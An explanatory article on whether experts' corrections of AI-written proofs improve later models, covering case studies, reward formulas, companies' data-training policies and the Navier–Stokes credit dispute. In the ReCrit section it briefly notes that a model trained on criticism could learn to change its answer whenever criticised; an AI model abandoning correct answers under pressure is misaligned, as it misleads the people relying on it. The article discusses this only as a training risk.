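# Whether AI-assisted mathematics improves the AI that produced it: expert corrections, model training and the evidence for a feedback loop

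## From an expert's correction to a better model

AI-assisted mathematics is research in which mathematicians use language models, programs that generate text piece by piece, to search the literature, run calculations and write proofs. The models' proofs often contain errors, and specialists spend much time finding them. Some people expect the corrections to help train the next model, which would produce better mathematics for specialists to correct in turn. Whether that happens depends on how developers build models and on what becomes of a correction after a mathematician makes it.

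One well-documented correction comes from Marc Lackenby, a topologist at Oxford. Google gave him early access to the AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system in which several language-model agents divide up a research problem and review one another's work. He gave it Problem 21.10 from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems in group theory. The problem asks whether every finite group has a "just finite" presentation. A presentation describes a group by a list of generators and a list of relations, which are equations the generators must satisfy. A presentation of a finite group is just finite if deleting any one relation leaves an infinite group.

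Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe what followed. One agent's computer search found two presentations that were not just finite, but this did not settle the question because a group has many presentations. During review, another agent found a method that might prove the statement, and the system wrote it up. A reviewing agent then found a flaw, so the proof reached Lackenby already marked as incorrect. He read it anyway, found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", and saw from the reviewer's objection how to fill the gap.

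The strategy takes each relation, which sets some expression r equal to 1, and replaces it with two relations that use an extra generator b: r⁻¹br = b² and b⁻¹rb = r². Together these force both b and r to equal 1, so the group stays the same. Deleting either one should make the group infinite. Deleting the second leaves two groups glued together along the powers of r. One of them is H, the group that the original presentation gives without the relation r = 1. The glued group is infinite unless one of the two groups consists entirely of powers of r. Lackenby (2026), in *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation*, reports that the system was stopped by the possibility that H is such a group. His published proof rules this out in a few lines. H would then be cyclic, meaning that a single element generates it, and the original group would have to be cyclic too. The proof gives cyclic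 groups a separate presentation at the start, so the case never arises. The system confirmed his fix and wrote it up. Lackenby then generalised the result, and a final automated review found two minor issues.

Lackenby's correction improved a proof. It also improved the system's answer within that session, because the agents could build on it. Improving the underlying language models would have required changing their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use a model. Zheng and colleagues built the system on standard, commercially available models with no custom training, and they report no later training on Lackenby's correction. They hope that testers' feedback will inform "future benchmarking and development directions", which could mean training but could equally mean a better interface.

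An AI system can improve substantially while its model's weights stay fixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the co-mathematician on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult problems with checkable answers. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model on which it mainly runs, scored 19%. Parallel lines of work, compulsory review, better tools and a larger computing budget produced the gain without retraining, and Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system that the agents could call, may have contributed. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, calls this inference-time scaling, which means spending more computation when the model is in use and leaving its weights unchanged.

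Ernest Ryu, who works on optimisation theory at UCLA, corrected ChatGPT in much the same way. He wanted to settle whether an algorithm of Yurii Nesterov's always converges, a question open since 1983. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful steps in them. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and pasted them into a new prompt. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he said. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours over three days, and the full result a few days later.

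His corrections worked because they were in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. Carbone (2025), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, points out that the window includes the user's corrections and that a model has no inherent memory between sessions. A new chat therefore starts without the corrections unless the user supplies them again.

Written notes can preserve a correction after the session ends. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project to translate economics and computation papers into Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A proof written in Lean is called a formal proof, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the formal proofs, Lean checked them, and a human user corrected the places where the translation didn't match the paper. Those corrections went into a file of standing instructions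 for future agents, but they help only agents that read the file.

Training on corrections changes the model's weights, so users do not have to paste anything in. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) reports training a model on deliberately broken Lean proofs, each paired with the correct original and an explanation of the error. The share of test proofs the model repaired at the first try rose from 1.1% to 27.4%, slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, an existing specialised prover, managed under the same conditions. No expert corrected the proofs, however. A program made the errors and a language model wrote the explanations, so the experiment shows that training on repairs can improve a model, but it does not test what a mathematician's repairs would add.

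### How training changes the weights

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers build such a model in stages, and they could use an expert's correction at any of them.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in writing that includes textbooks, lecture notes and research papers. Nobody marks this text right or wrong. It can include corrected proofs published in journals, but also mistaken ones. Carbone notes that models inherit errors from their sources, including retracted papers.

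In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers that someone has chosen. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, give the equation 2x + 5 = 13 as an example. The target text shows the steps, subtracting 5 from both sides and dividing by 2, before giving x = 4, so the model learns to show its working. In their view, this adds no new reasoning ability and only brings out ability the model already has from pretraining. A proof that an expert has repaired could serve as a target too.

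In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a problem instead of learning from a supplied answer. Each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward can be 1 for a calculation whose final answer matches the known one, or for a formal proof that Lean accepts, and 0 otherwise. Such rewards are called verifiable because a mechanical check computes them, without a person judging the attempt.

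Most mathematicians, however, write their proofs in ordinary language, where no mechanical check is available. Chen and Jiang observe that a phrase such as "by a standard lemma" may satisfy a human reader but gives a computer nothing to check. One remedy is to train a model, called a verifier, to judge whether a proof is correct, so that its verdict can serve as the reward. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a paper on training models for olympiad problems, cites DeepSeekMath-V2 as an example. That system has one model to generate proofs, a verifier to judge them and a "meta-verifier" to check the verifier. A verifier has to learn to judge proofs well, and experts' grades are an obvious source of training data.

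Rewards of 1 and 0 also discard a lot of information. The flawed proof that Lackenby fixed would have scored 0, the same as a page of nonsense.

To turn rewards into changes of weights, much current training uses a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, group relative policy optimisation. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt i has reward r_i, its advantage is

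A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so, in proportion to these numbers. With only one right attempt in eight, that attempt would get about +2.65, so a rare success pulls harder than a common one.

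In the basic version of the formula, every token of an attempt carries the same advantage, so a good idea in a failed proof becomes less probable along with the mistake. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It also learns nothing from problems it always solves. When every attempt at a proof has failed, a mathematician who repairs the proof can therefore supply something that reinforcement learning on 1s and 0s cannot, but the repair would have to be used in training another way, for example as a target for fine-tuning.

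### The argument for a feedback loop

With the stages laid out, the claim that AI-assisted mathematics improves the AI behind it comes down to four premises:

1. Developers collect experts' corrections and have them available for training.
2. They can turn those corrections into a training signal, such as a target text or a reward.
3. That signal improves the model's mathematics beyond what its other training would have given.
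4. The improvement makes the next round of mathematics and correction larger or faster.

The argument needs all of these premises. Whether corrections are collected depends partly on whether companies train on their customers' conversations, and a correction that stays in a private chat or a mathematician's notes can't be used for training. A correction that does reach the model might teach it only what it would have learned anyway from a million automatically checked problems. The last premise could fail even if corrections improve the model, because the remaining errors might be subtler and take specialists twice as long to find, which would slow the next round of corrections.

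Several mathematicians have published parts of the argument. Carbone imagines an "AlphaMath" that starts with only the axioms and inference rules of set theory and teaches itself by trying to prove theorems. She writes that over time, "with human feedback", it would begin to recognise the patterns and strategies that lead to successful proofs. She describes such a system as a likely future development and offers no measurement of what the human feedback would contribute.

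*On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) is closer to present practice. Its authors used Codex and Anthropic's Claude to find solutions to open problems, most of them from the collection that Lackenby used, and checked every argument themselves. They published partly because verified solutions may improve the body of mathematics on which later reasoning systems train. They are right to say only "may", because they have pretraining in mind, where a handful of papers joins a vast amount of other text, and because a finished paper usually contains the correct proof without the mistakes that came before it. Lackenby's paper is a partial exception, since its methods section identifies the case that the system failed to handle. A later model could in principle train on both the gap and the repair.

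Work on the same notebook also gives a reason to doubt the third premise. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes formal proofs, found solutions to eight of the problems. People chose the problems, helped translate them into Lean, and for some split a hard step into lemmas. They also reworded problems so that Aristotle would not recognise them as open, because it then tried a wider range of strategies. Lean, however, checked the proofs. When a proof checker can check each attempt, a developer gets a reward for every one with almost no expert time, so expert corrections are worth collecting only if they provide more information than whether an attempt is right or wrong.

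Mathematics could also improve AI without any expert corrections. Training is a large computation, and a theorem or algorithm that reduced the computation required would let developers train a stronger model on the same budget. The result would have to reduce a computation that takes up a substantial share of training, and developers would have to adopt it. With ChatGPT's help, Ryu proved a result about Nesterov's algorithm, a variant of gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that underlies the training of neural networks. The proof shows that the algorithm eventually settles on the best value for a well-behaved class of functions, but this doesn't reduce the computation needed to train a model.

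## Whether experts' corrections reach the training data

Evidence for the first premise, that developers collect experts' corrections and have them available for training, can fall short. A company may have permission to train on a mathematician's correction but discard it before it reaches a training set. It may also train on the correction without improving the next model. Permissions are the easiest part to check because companies publish them in some detail, but they publish much less about what they actually train on.

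### Chats on personal and business accounts

Ryu corrected ChatGPT in ordinary chats. Whether a company may train on such chats depends mainly on the type of account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* set out those companies' terms, and Google has a privacy page for Gemini Apps, its consumer chatbot. Two outside summaries cover business customers: *Anthropic Privacy Update*, a news report on a change Anthropic made in autumn 2025, and a guide from Proton, a privacy company that competes with Google. Business use includes the programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model.

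| Company | Personal account | Business account or API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out | Does not train on content unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on chats and Claude Code sessions if the user allows it | The 2025 change that allowed training does not apply |
| Google | Uses Gemini chats to improve its models, subject to a setting | Does not train models for other customers on Workspace or paid API content without permission |

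Under these defaults, the type of account can determine whether a correction is available for training, regardless of its content. OpenAI does not train by default on data from services such as ChatGPT Edu, its product for universities. If a mathematician points out a false lemma through a university's ChatGPT Edu account, OpenAI therefore cannot train on the message unless the university has opted in. The same message from a personal account is available for training unless the mathematician has opted out.

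Feedback buttons are an exception. If a user who has opted out gives a response a thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. A thumbs down is about the simplest correction an expert can make to a wrong proof, but it could also let OpenAI train on an unpublished argument the expert had pasted in earlier.

Anthropic has exceptions too. It may use chats flagged for safety review, including to train models for its safety team, whatever the user has chosen. It also treats joining some programmes, such as Trusted Tester, as explicit consent to training. The current arrangement for ordinary users began with a revised privacy policy, first scheduled for 28 September 2025 and then moved to 8 October. *Anthropic Privacy Update* cites a concern from the news site TechCrunch that the design of the consent screen may nudge users towards sharing. If it does, Anthropic receives more chats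 than it would with a neutral design, and some mathematicians may not realise that they agreed to share theirs.

According to the May 2026 version of Google's page, users can control whether Google uses their data to improve its AI, but the setting doesn't stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Human reviewers, some from outside contractors, also read some chats. Google asks users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, which could include a mathematician's unfinished proof.

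The filters that companies describe target personal information. Before OpenAI uses ChatGPT conversations, it separates them from users' accounts and filters out identifying details, according to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence*. Such a filter should leave a lemma intact, but it may remove the evidence that an expert wrote the correction. Without the account details, a topologist's remark that a step fails looks much like the same remark from a confused student, so the developer needs some other way to tell which of them is right.

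There is good evidence that chats in general are used for training. OpenAI states that it improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations, unless they opt out. The blog post *Your data never left your computer* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex. He added that every company building language models does this. Neither statement indicates how many of those conversations contain a specialist's correction of a proof, or whether OpenAI picks such conversations out.

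### Paid work, collaborations and public posts

When a developer pays for annotation (writing problems, grading answers or marking errors for use in training), there is rarely doubt that it has permission to use the work. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists "human trainers and researchers" among the sources of its data. OpenAI's privacy document includes AI trainers among the people whose feedback the company uses. Some annotation may also come through other firms, since OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* mentions data from "third-party partnerships".

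A developer that pays a mathematician to grade its model's work knows who gave each grade, can ask for the reasons behind it and can have a second specialist check it. It can also choose the problems, and so collect corrections of the mistakes its current model makes. Paid work is therefore probably the surest way for an expert's judgement to reach training, even if chats supply far more text. The California summary shows that paid human feedback is a source of training data. However, it doesn't give the number of trainers, their fields or the name of any partner, so it doesn't show that mathematicians contribute much of that feedback.

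In a formal collaboration, the agreement between the mathematician and the laboratory, rather than a default setting, determines whether the laboratory can train on the mathematician's corrections. Such projects can produce unusually complete records. When Lackenby worked with Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, the system kept the failed proof, the reviewing agent's objection and his repair in order, and he was a known expert. Google DeepMind did not report training on this record, but a laboratory could ask for such material in the agreement, as Anthropic in effect does with its testers.

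A developer can collect criticism that a mathematician posts in public without an agreement with the mathematician. OpenAI lists publicly available information from the internet among its training sources, and the opt-out in a ChatGPT account covers conversations with ChatGPT, not comments on a blog. Using a public post is harder than collecting it, because the comment may be on one site and the flawed proof on another, and the developer has to match them before a model can learn what was wrong with the proof. A public correction can also help without any training, because an agent with web access can read it while working on a problem.

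In an open letter about the Caltech Mathathon, some mathematicians object to unpaid checking of AI proofs. Their complaint is about labour, and it would stand even if nobody used the checks afterwards. The claim that AI models are trained on the checks needs separate evidence that the organisers or participants recorded them, that a developer received them, and that the developer put them into a training set.

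### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 two mathematicians had reason to ask whether their work had followed one of these routes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by these equations can develop a singularity, or "blow up", with its speed growing without bound in a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version that leaves out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. For either set of equations, mathematicians can look for blowup in a fluid left to itself or in a "forced" fluid that a smooth outside force pushes.

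Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had studied forced blowup for almost a year. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Buckmaster, they put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. They obtained blowup for the forced Euler equations on 15 August, according to a public statement by Buckmaster described in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

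OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the chronology. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the unforced Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. A group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof of forced blowup on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

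OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians on 6 September. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them, and OpenAI's staff replied that it had not searched through users' data. When he asked again about training, he "did not get an answer", according to his statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. The staff's reply addressed whether agents had read the drafts while they worked. Training on the drafts could still have left something from them in the model's weights, even if no agent ever opened them.

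OpenAI announced its proof on 8 September. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and wrote that "no specific user data was accessed in order to solve this problem". It added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported this caveat along with the company's defaults, which are not to train on enterprise customers' data and to let users of personal accounts opt out.

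On the evening of 9 September the company went much further, telling the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" could have affected the system and expressly ruling out an effect through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The two statements can both be true. The first covered both men and had no time limit, while the second covered Buckmaster's prompts to Codex since roughly 9 July. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August, the part of the work most likely to have been valuable to a competitor, but excludes most of the project's earlier months. As worded, the second statement also excludes anything Alpöge typed.

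OpenAI could have several reasons for such confidence. Buckmaster might have had a business account or opted out, or OpenAI might take more than two months to move a chat into training. The company's statement did not give the reason. An exclusion based on account type would normally cover the whole project, so a delay before training explains the time limit somewhat better, though OpenAI may simply have been answering a question about recent prompts.

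Whether OpenAI had permission to train on the drafts is also unsettled. Live Science reports that it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex as an individual or under an enterprise agreement. OpenAI's terms would have allowed training on the drafts if the account was personal and training was left on, but would have ruled it out by default for a business account.

Nobody has produced evidence that the training took place. Buckmaster wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and said that he was accusing no one. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, says that the concern is technically plausible under OpenAI's consumer terms but that nothing shows the private work trained the model. Joseph Perla, whose company makes software compatible with OpenAI's products, told Axios that all the laboratories read users' chats and copy their ideas, but Smithsonian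 Magazine's account of the remark includes no supporting evidence.

Much of Buckmaster's suspicion came from the method. He wrote that "forced" was "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was working in that direction. But the European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one from Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Buckmaster also credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his own approach. OpenAI's agents could read a cached copy of the internet. Two of the four official versions of the Millennium problem also allow a smooth force, and OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to these versions. The agents could therefore have arrived at forcing without help from the Codex drafts, so the shared method is weak evidence that the model had trained on them.

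OpenAI's main counterargument is that the proofs differ significantly. In the Euler case even the theorems differ, since OpenAI's agents found blowup without a force and the two mathematicians found it with one. Buckmaster disputes that the approaches are different. The difference between the theorems is evidence against simple copying, but it is weaker evidence against training. A model trained on drafts about forced blowup might get better at blowup problems generally and then prove a different theorem.

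Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, told Wired, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." This denial also covers only what the agents received as input, not training. Buckmaster also alleges that Bubeck pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor, and that when Buckmaster threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory". They bear on who deserves credit, not on whether the drafts reached the training data.

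The dispute may reduce the amount of expert material available for training. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warned on Mastodon that even a rumour of progress can now set off a massive AI effort to reach the result first, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions. Those who share his concern can also opt out of training, move to business accounts or keep their best ideas out of chatbots. Developers would then lose corrections from people working on unsolved problems, whose judgement is the hardest to replace.

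### How long a correction takes to reach a model

The feedback loop needs corrections to reach the model in time to help with the next round of mathematics. Judging by OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes effort, the last step, putting new weights into use, can take only days inside a company. OpenAI's internal model started work on Millennium problems four days after its training began, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version when one became available during the effort.

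A correction can help a company's own mathematical work well before it helps the mathematician who made it, because customers get new models later than the company does. OpenAI's internal model was still in training on 8 September, and the company presented it as an indication of what to expect from upcoming models. Developers also have to test a model before releasing it.

The earlier step is slower and less visible: the wait between a mathematician typing a correction and that correction entering a training run. OpenAI gives no figure for this wait in its terms, but storage periods set a loose upper limit. *Anthropic Privacy Update* reports that Anthropic keeps the chats of users who allow training for up to five years. Notebookcheck, a technology site, quotes Google's rule that chats read by human reviewers stay on file for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. A correction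 made in 2026 could therefore enter a training run that year or in 2029. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, although a young company's pace is weak evidence of current practice.

The delay also depends on how a correction reaches the developer. A developer that commissions grades can schedule them for a particular training run, so paid work should have the shortest delay. A public post has to wait until the developer next collects text from the internet. Chats need filtering first, and under OpenAI's terms, opting out stops the use of new conversations but does not withdraw earlier ones.

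### What a company would have to disclose

To settle the question about the Codex drafts, OpenAI would first have to state which type of account each of the two mathematicians used and which training settings applied throughout the project. Those settings include a separate Codex control for training on "full environments", which the opt-out in ChatGPT's settings does not affect. These facts would show whether OpenAI had permission to train on the drafts.

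OpenAI would then have to search its training sets. It separates conversations from accounts before using them, so a search under a user's name might find nothing even if the text were there. This may be why, on 8 September, the company could not rule out a connection. Searching for distinctive formulas and sentences from the drafts would work better, but it could still miss material that had been reworked into synthetic data, the program-generated training text that OpenAI also uses. The company would also need to give dates, so that outsiders could see whether a dataset containing the drafts was used to train the model that found the proof or only a later one.

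The phrase "used to improve our models" would also need a definition. Willison, who was frustrated with such phrases before the dispute, asks what a laboratory means when it says this about a user's data. A developer might change the model's weights directly, by training it to reproduce a draft or by turning the user's corrections into rewards, or it might just study the chats to find out where its product fails.

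Finding the drafts in a training set would still not show that they made a difference. A witness told Canadian parliamentarians in January 2024 that it was then technically impossible to trace a model's prediction back to the data behind it (openparliament.ca, 2024). The most direct test would be to train a second model in the same way without the drafts and give it the same problem. This would be very expensive for a leading model, since OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes search alone in the millions of dollars. If OpenAI had kept a version of the model from before the drafts went in, it could test that version instead. Success would show that the drafts were unnecessary, but a failure might have nothing to do with the drafts, because the later version would have had other training as well.

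Totals would be more useful for assessing the feedback loop as a whole than the history of any single draft. A developer would have to publish how many expert corrections of mathematics it trains on, how many came from paid graders and how many from users, and how much worse its models do without them. OpenAI's California summary lists broad categories of data and describes datasets of "trillions of tokens", but doesn't break them down by subject or source. An independent auditor could check the missing figures inside the company without exposing anyone's unpublished proofs.

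## How a correction is turned into a training signal

To train a model on a mathematician's correction, a developer must convert it into either a number that scores the model's work or a text that the model learns to reproduce. Each form keeps only some of what the expert knows.

Suppose a model has to prove that 24 divides p² − 1 whenever p is a prime number greater than 3, and writes these six steps:

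1. p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1).
2. p is odd, so p − 1 and p + 1 are both even.
3. One of the three consecutive integers p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3. It isn't p, so 3 divides (p − 1)(p + 1).
4. The product of two even numbers is always a multiple of 8, so 8 divides (p − 1)(p + 1).
5. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor, 24 divides (p − 1)(p + 1).
6. Therefore 24 divides p² − 1.

Step 4 is false, because 2 × 6 = 12 is not a multiple of 8. It can be repaired by using the fact that p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and their product is a multiple of 8. The other five steps can stay.

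### Five ways to encode the correction

An overall grade takes the expert the least effort. On a scale where 0 means a failed proof, 0.5 a proof with a repairable flaw and 1 a complete proof, this one might get 0.5. The developer can use the grade directly as a reward, which makes proofs like this one more or less likely depending on how the model's other attempts scored. The developer can also use the grade to train a second model, a grader, whose own reward is

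1 − |predicted grade − expert grade|

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier learns from experts' grades by earning more reward the closer its predictions are to them. For this proof, a grader that predicts 0.5 earns a reward of 1, while one that predicts 0 or 1 earns 0.5. Neither use of the grade involves step 4, so a grader could earn the full reward by predicting 0.5 even if it wrongly faulted step 2.

With a preference, the expert reads two proofs and picks the better one. Say the other proof has the sound version of step 4. The developer trains a reward model, which gives every proof a score r, to minimise

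−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the two proofs equally, this quantity, the loss, is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the sound proof scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so training moves the scores towards the expert's ranking. Asperti and colleagues explain why developers add this stage: human judgements are costly, and a trained reward model can score new text without them. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards text with high scores. A preference sets no fixed standard, however. Both proofs could be wrong, and the expert would still have to choose one.

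Step labels record where the proof fails. The expert marks steps 1 to 3 correct and step 4 wrong. A model trained on such labels estimates, for each step t, the probability p_t that the step is correct, and minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ [y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t)]

where y_t is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives step 4 a probability of 0.9, that step adds 2.30 to the loss. At 0.1, it adds only 0.11. Steps 5 and 6 are awkward to label, because each follows from the step before it but rests on a false claim. Two careful experts could disagree about them, and the developer can avoid the problem by using labels only up to the first error. The trained model can then supply a reward for each step, so that the language model keeps steps 1 to 3 and becomes less likely to write step 4. The labels don't contain a replacement for step 4, so the language model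 has to find one by trial.

A written critique can contain the replacement. The expert might write: "Step 4 fails for 2 × 6. But p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one is a multiple of 4." The developer can train a model to produce this text when it receives the problem x and the flawed proof, by minimising

−log π(critique | x, proof)

where π(text | prompt) is the probability that the model gives to a text after a prompt. This pushes the model to find errors and explain them. It doesn't directly push the model to write better proofs, so whether it does is a matter for experiment.

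Finally, the expert can supply a repaired proof, y*. The developer uses it as a target for supervised fine-tuning and minimises

−log π(y* | x)

The total is a sum over the tokens of the proof. A token the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Five of the six steps are the model's own text, so most of the total comes from the new step 4. If the expert instead wrote a new proof in a personal style, the total would be spread across every unfamiliar phrase, including those unrelated to the error.

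### How much each form can convey

A preference between two proofs carries at most 1 bit of information, the amount in one fair coin toss. A grade with three levels carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. For a six-step proof, the position of the first error has seven possible values, counting "no error", so it carries at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The average reaches these limits only when every outcome is equally likely. If 80% of a model's proofs get a grade of 0 and 10% get each of the other two grades, a grade carries 0.92 bits on average.

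A critique can carry far more information than a verdict. If the model's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, one token can carry up to 17 bits and a critique of 40 tokens up to 680. Much of that encodes grammar and word choice, however, and the number of bits in the expert's message doesn't measure how much mathematics the model learns. *MulFeRL* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen2.5-7B model that had already been through reinforcement learning could try each question again after receiving feedback. Its average over eight benchmarks was 43.8% with full written feedback, 41.4% with feedback on the outcome alone and 37.7% with a wrong verdict. Full written feedback may hold hundreds of times as many bits as a verdict, but it raised the average by only 2.4 points over outcome feedback, while a wrong verdict lowered it by 3.7.

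A critique is also harder to turn into a reward, because no standard formula converts a sentence about step 4 into a number. One workaround is to reward the effect of the critique. *ReCrit* (2026), a method for scientific questions, computes the reward from whether the model's answer was correct before and after the criticism. If all the feedback opposed the model's answer, the model could learn to change its answer whenever it was criticised, so the training mixes opposing, neutral and supportive comments. The method needs an answer that a computer can check, which the proof about primes doesn't offer. Comparing the proof's conclusion before and after the repair wouldn't help, because it was true both times.

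*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, in which the model attempts a problem, receives a critique and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the second attempt when given the original problem without the critique. The second attempt is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If eight first attempts all fail, ordinary reinforcement learning has no signal to learn from, but a successful second attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0 = +1. If two of the eight had succeeded, the weight would be 1 − 0.25 = +0.75.

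The same researchers tried the more obvious approach of rewarding the model for both attempts. Its second attempts improved but its first attempts barely did, so the model had learnt to use feedback but had hardly become better at answering without it. Their method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, and so did a variant that trains the model to predict the critique. An automated judge wrote the critiques.

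### Experiments with written critiques

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) is the best-known test of training models to criticise answers. The researchers took 50,000 questions with answers from educational websites, about two-thirds of them on mathematics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a critique of each answer. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. They then trained three base models, each with about 7 billion weights, to write these critiques. For comparison, they trained the same base models to imitate answers, including answers that GPT-4o had written to the same questions. In the tests, every model solved problems without any critique. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

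| Base model | Before training | After imitating GPT-4o's answers | After learning GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat the best form of imitation training by 3.5 to 10.4 points. The length of the critiques explains little of the gain, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% when trained on shorter ones. The result is surprising because the models weren't trained on the task they were tested on. A likely reason is that critiques make a model work through why a step holds or fails, which it doesn't have to do when copying an answer.

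It is less clear that the models learnt new mathematics. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeated the exercise using language models' critiques of many solutions to a single problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 32.2% to 42.2%, but fell to 22.9% when trained to imitate solutions to one problem. A single problem can't teach enough mathematics to explain a ten-point gain, so the critiques must mostly have brought out ability that the model already had, which is how Chen and Jiang describe supervised fine-tuning in general. Reinforcement learning on one problem scored two points lower than critique training on this model and one point higher on a smaller one.

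More recent work uses reasoning models. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compares critics trained on their own critiques with critics trained on those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Both corrected another model's solutions to the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. The original solutions were right 23.3% of the time. One round of correction raised this to 33.3% with the self-trained critic and 40.0% with the critic trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference between the critics is two problems.

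In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied a setup closer to a mathematician correcting a chatbot. A "teacher" model sees the reference solution and comments on a "student" model's errors without giving away the answer. The teacher can be the same model as the student, since its advantage comes from seeing the solution. Before training, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes repeated its wrong answer word for word after accurate criticism. After reinforcement learning on such conversations, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard applied mathematics problems.

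The trained student mainly got better at using corrections. In the version of the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, its first answers were no better than those of students trained by imitation or by ordinary reinforcement learning. It did better than they did only as the teacher's comments accumulated. When the researchers also trained a student to predict the teacher's comments, it could criticise and correct its own work without a teacher. But they say they have not solved how to make what a model learns in a conversation last. A model trained this way would make better use of corrections from someone like Ryu, but would still not retain them after the chat ended.

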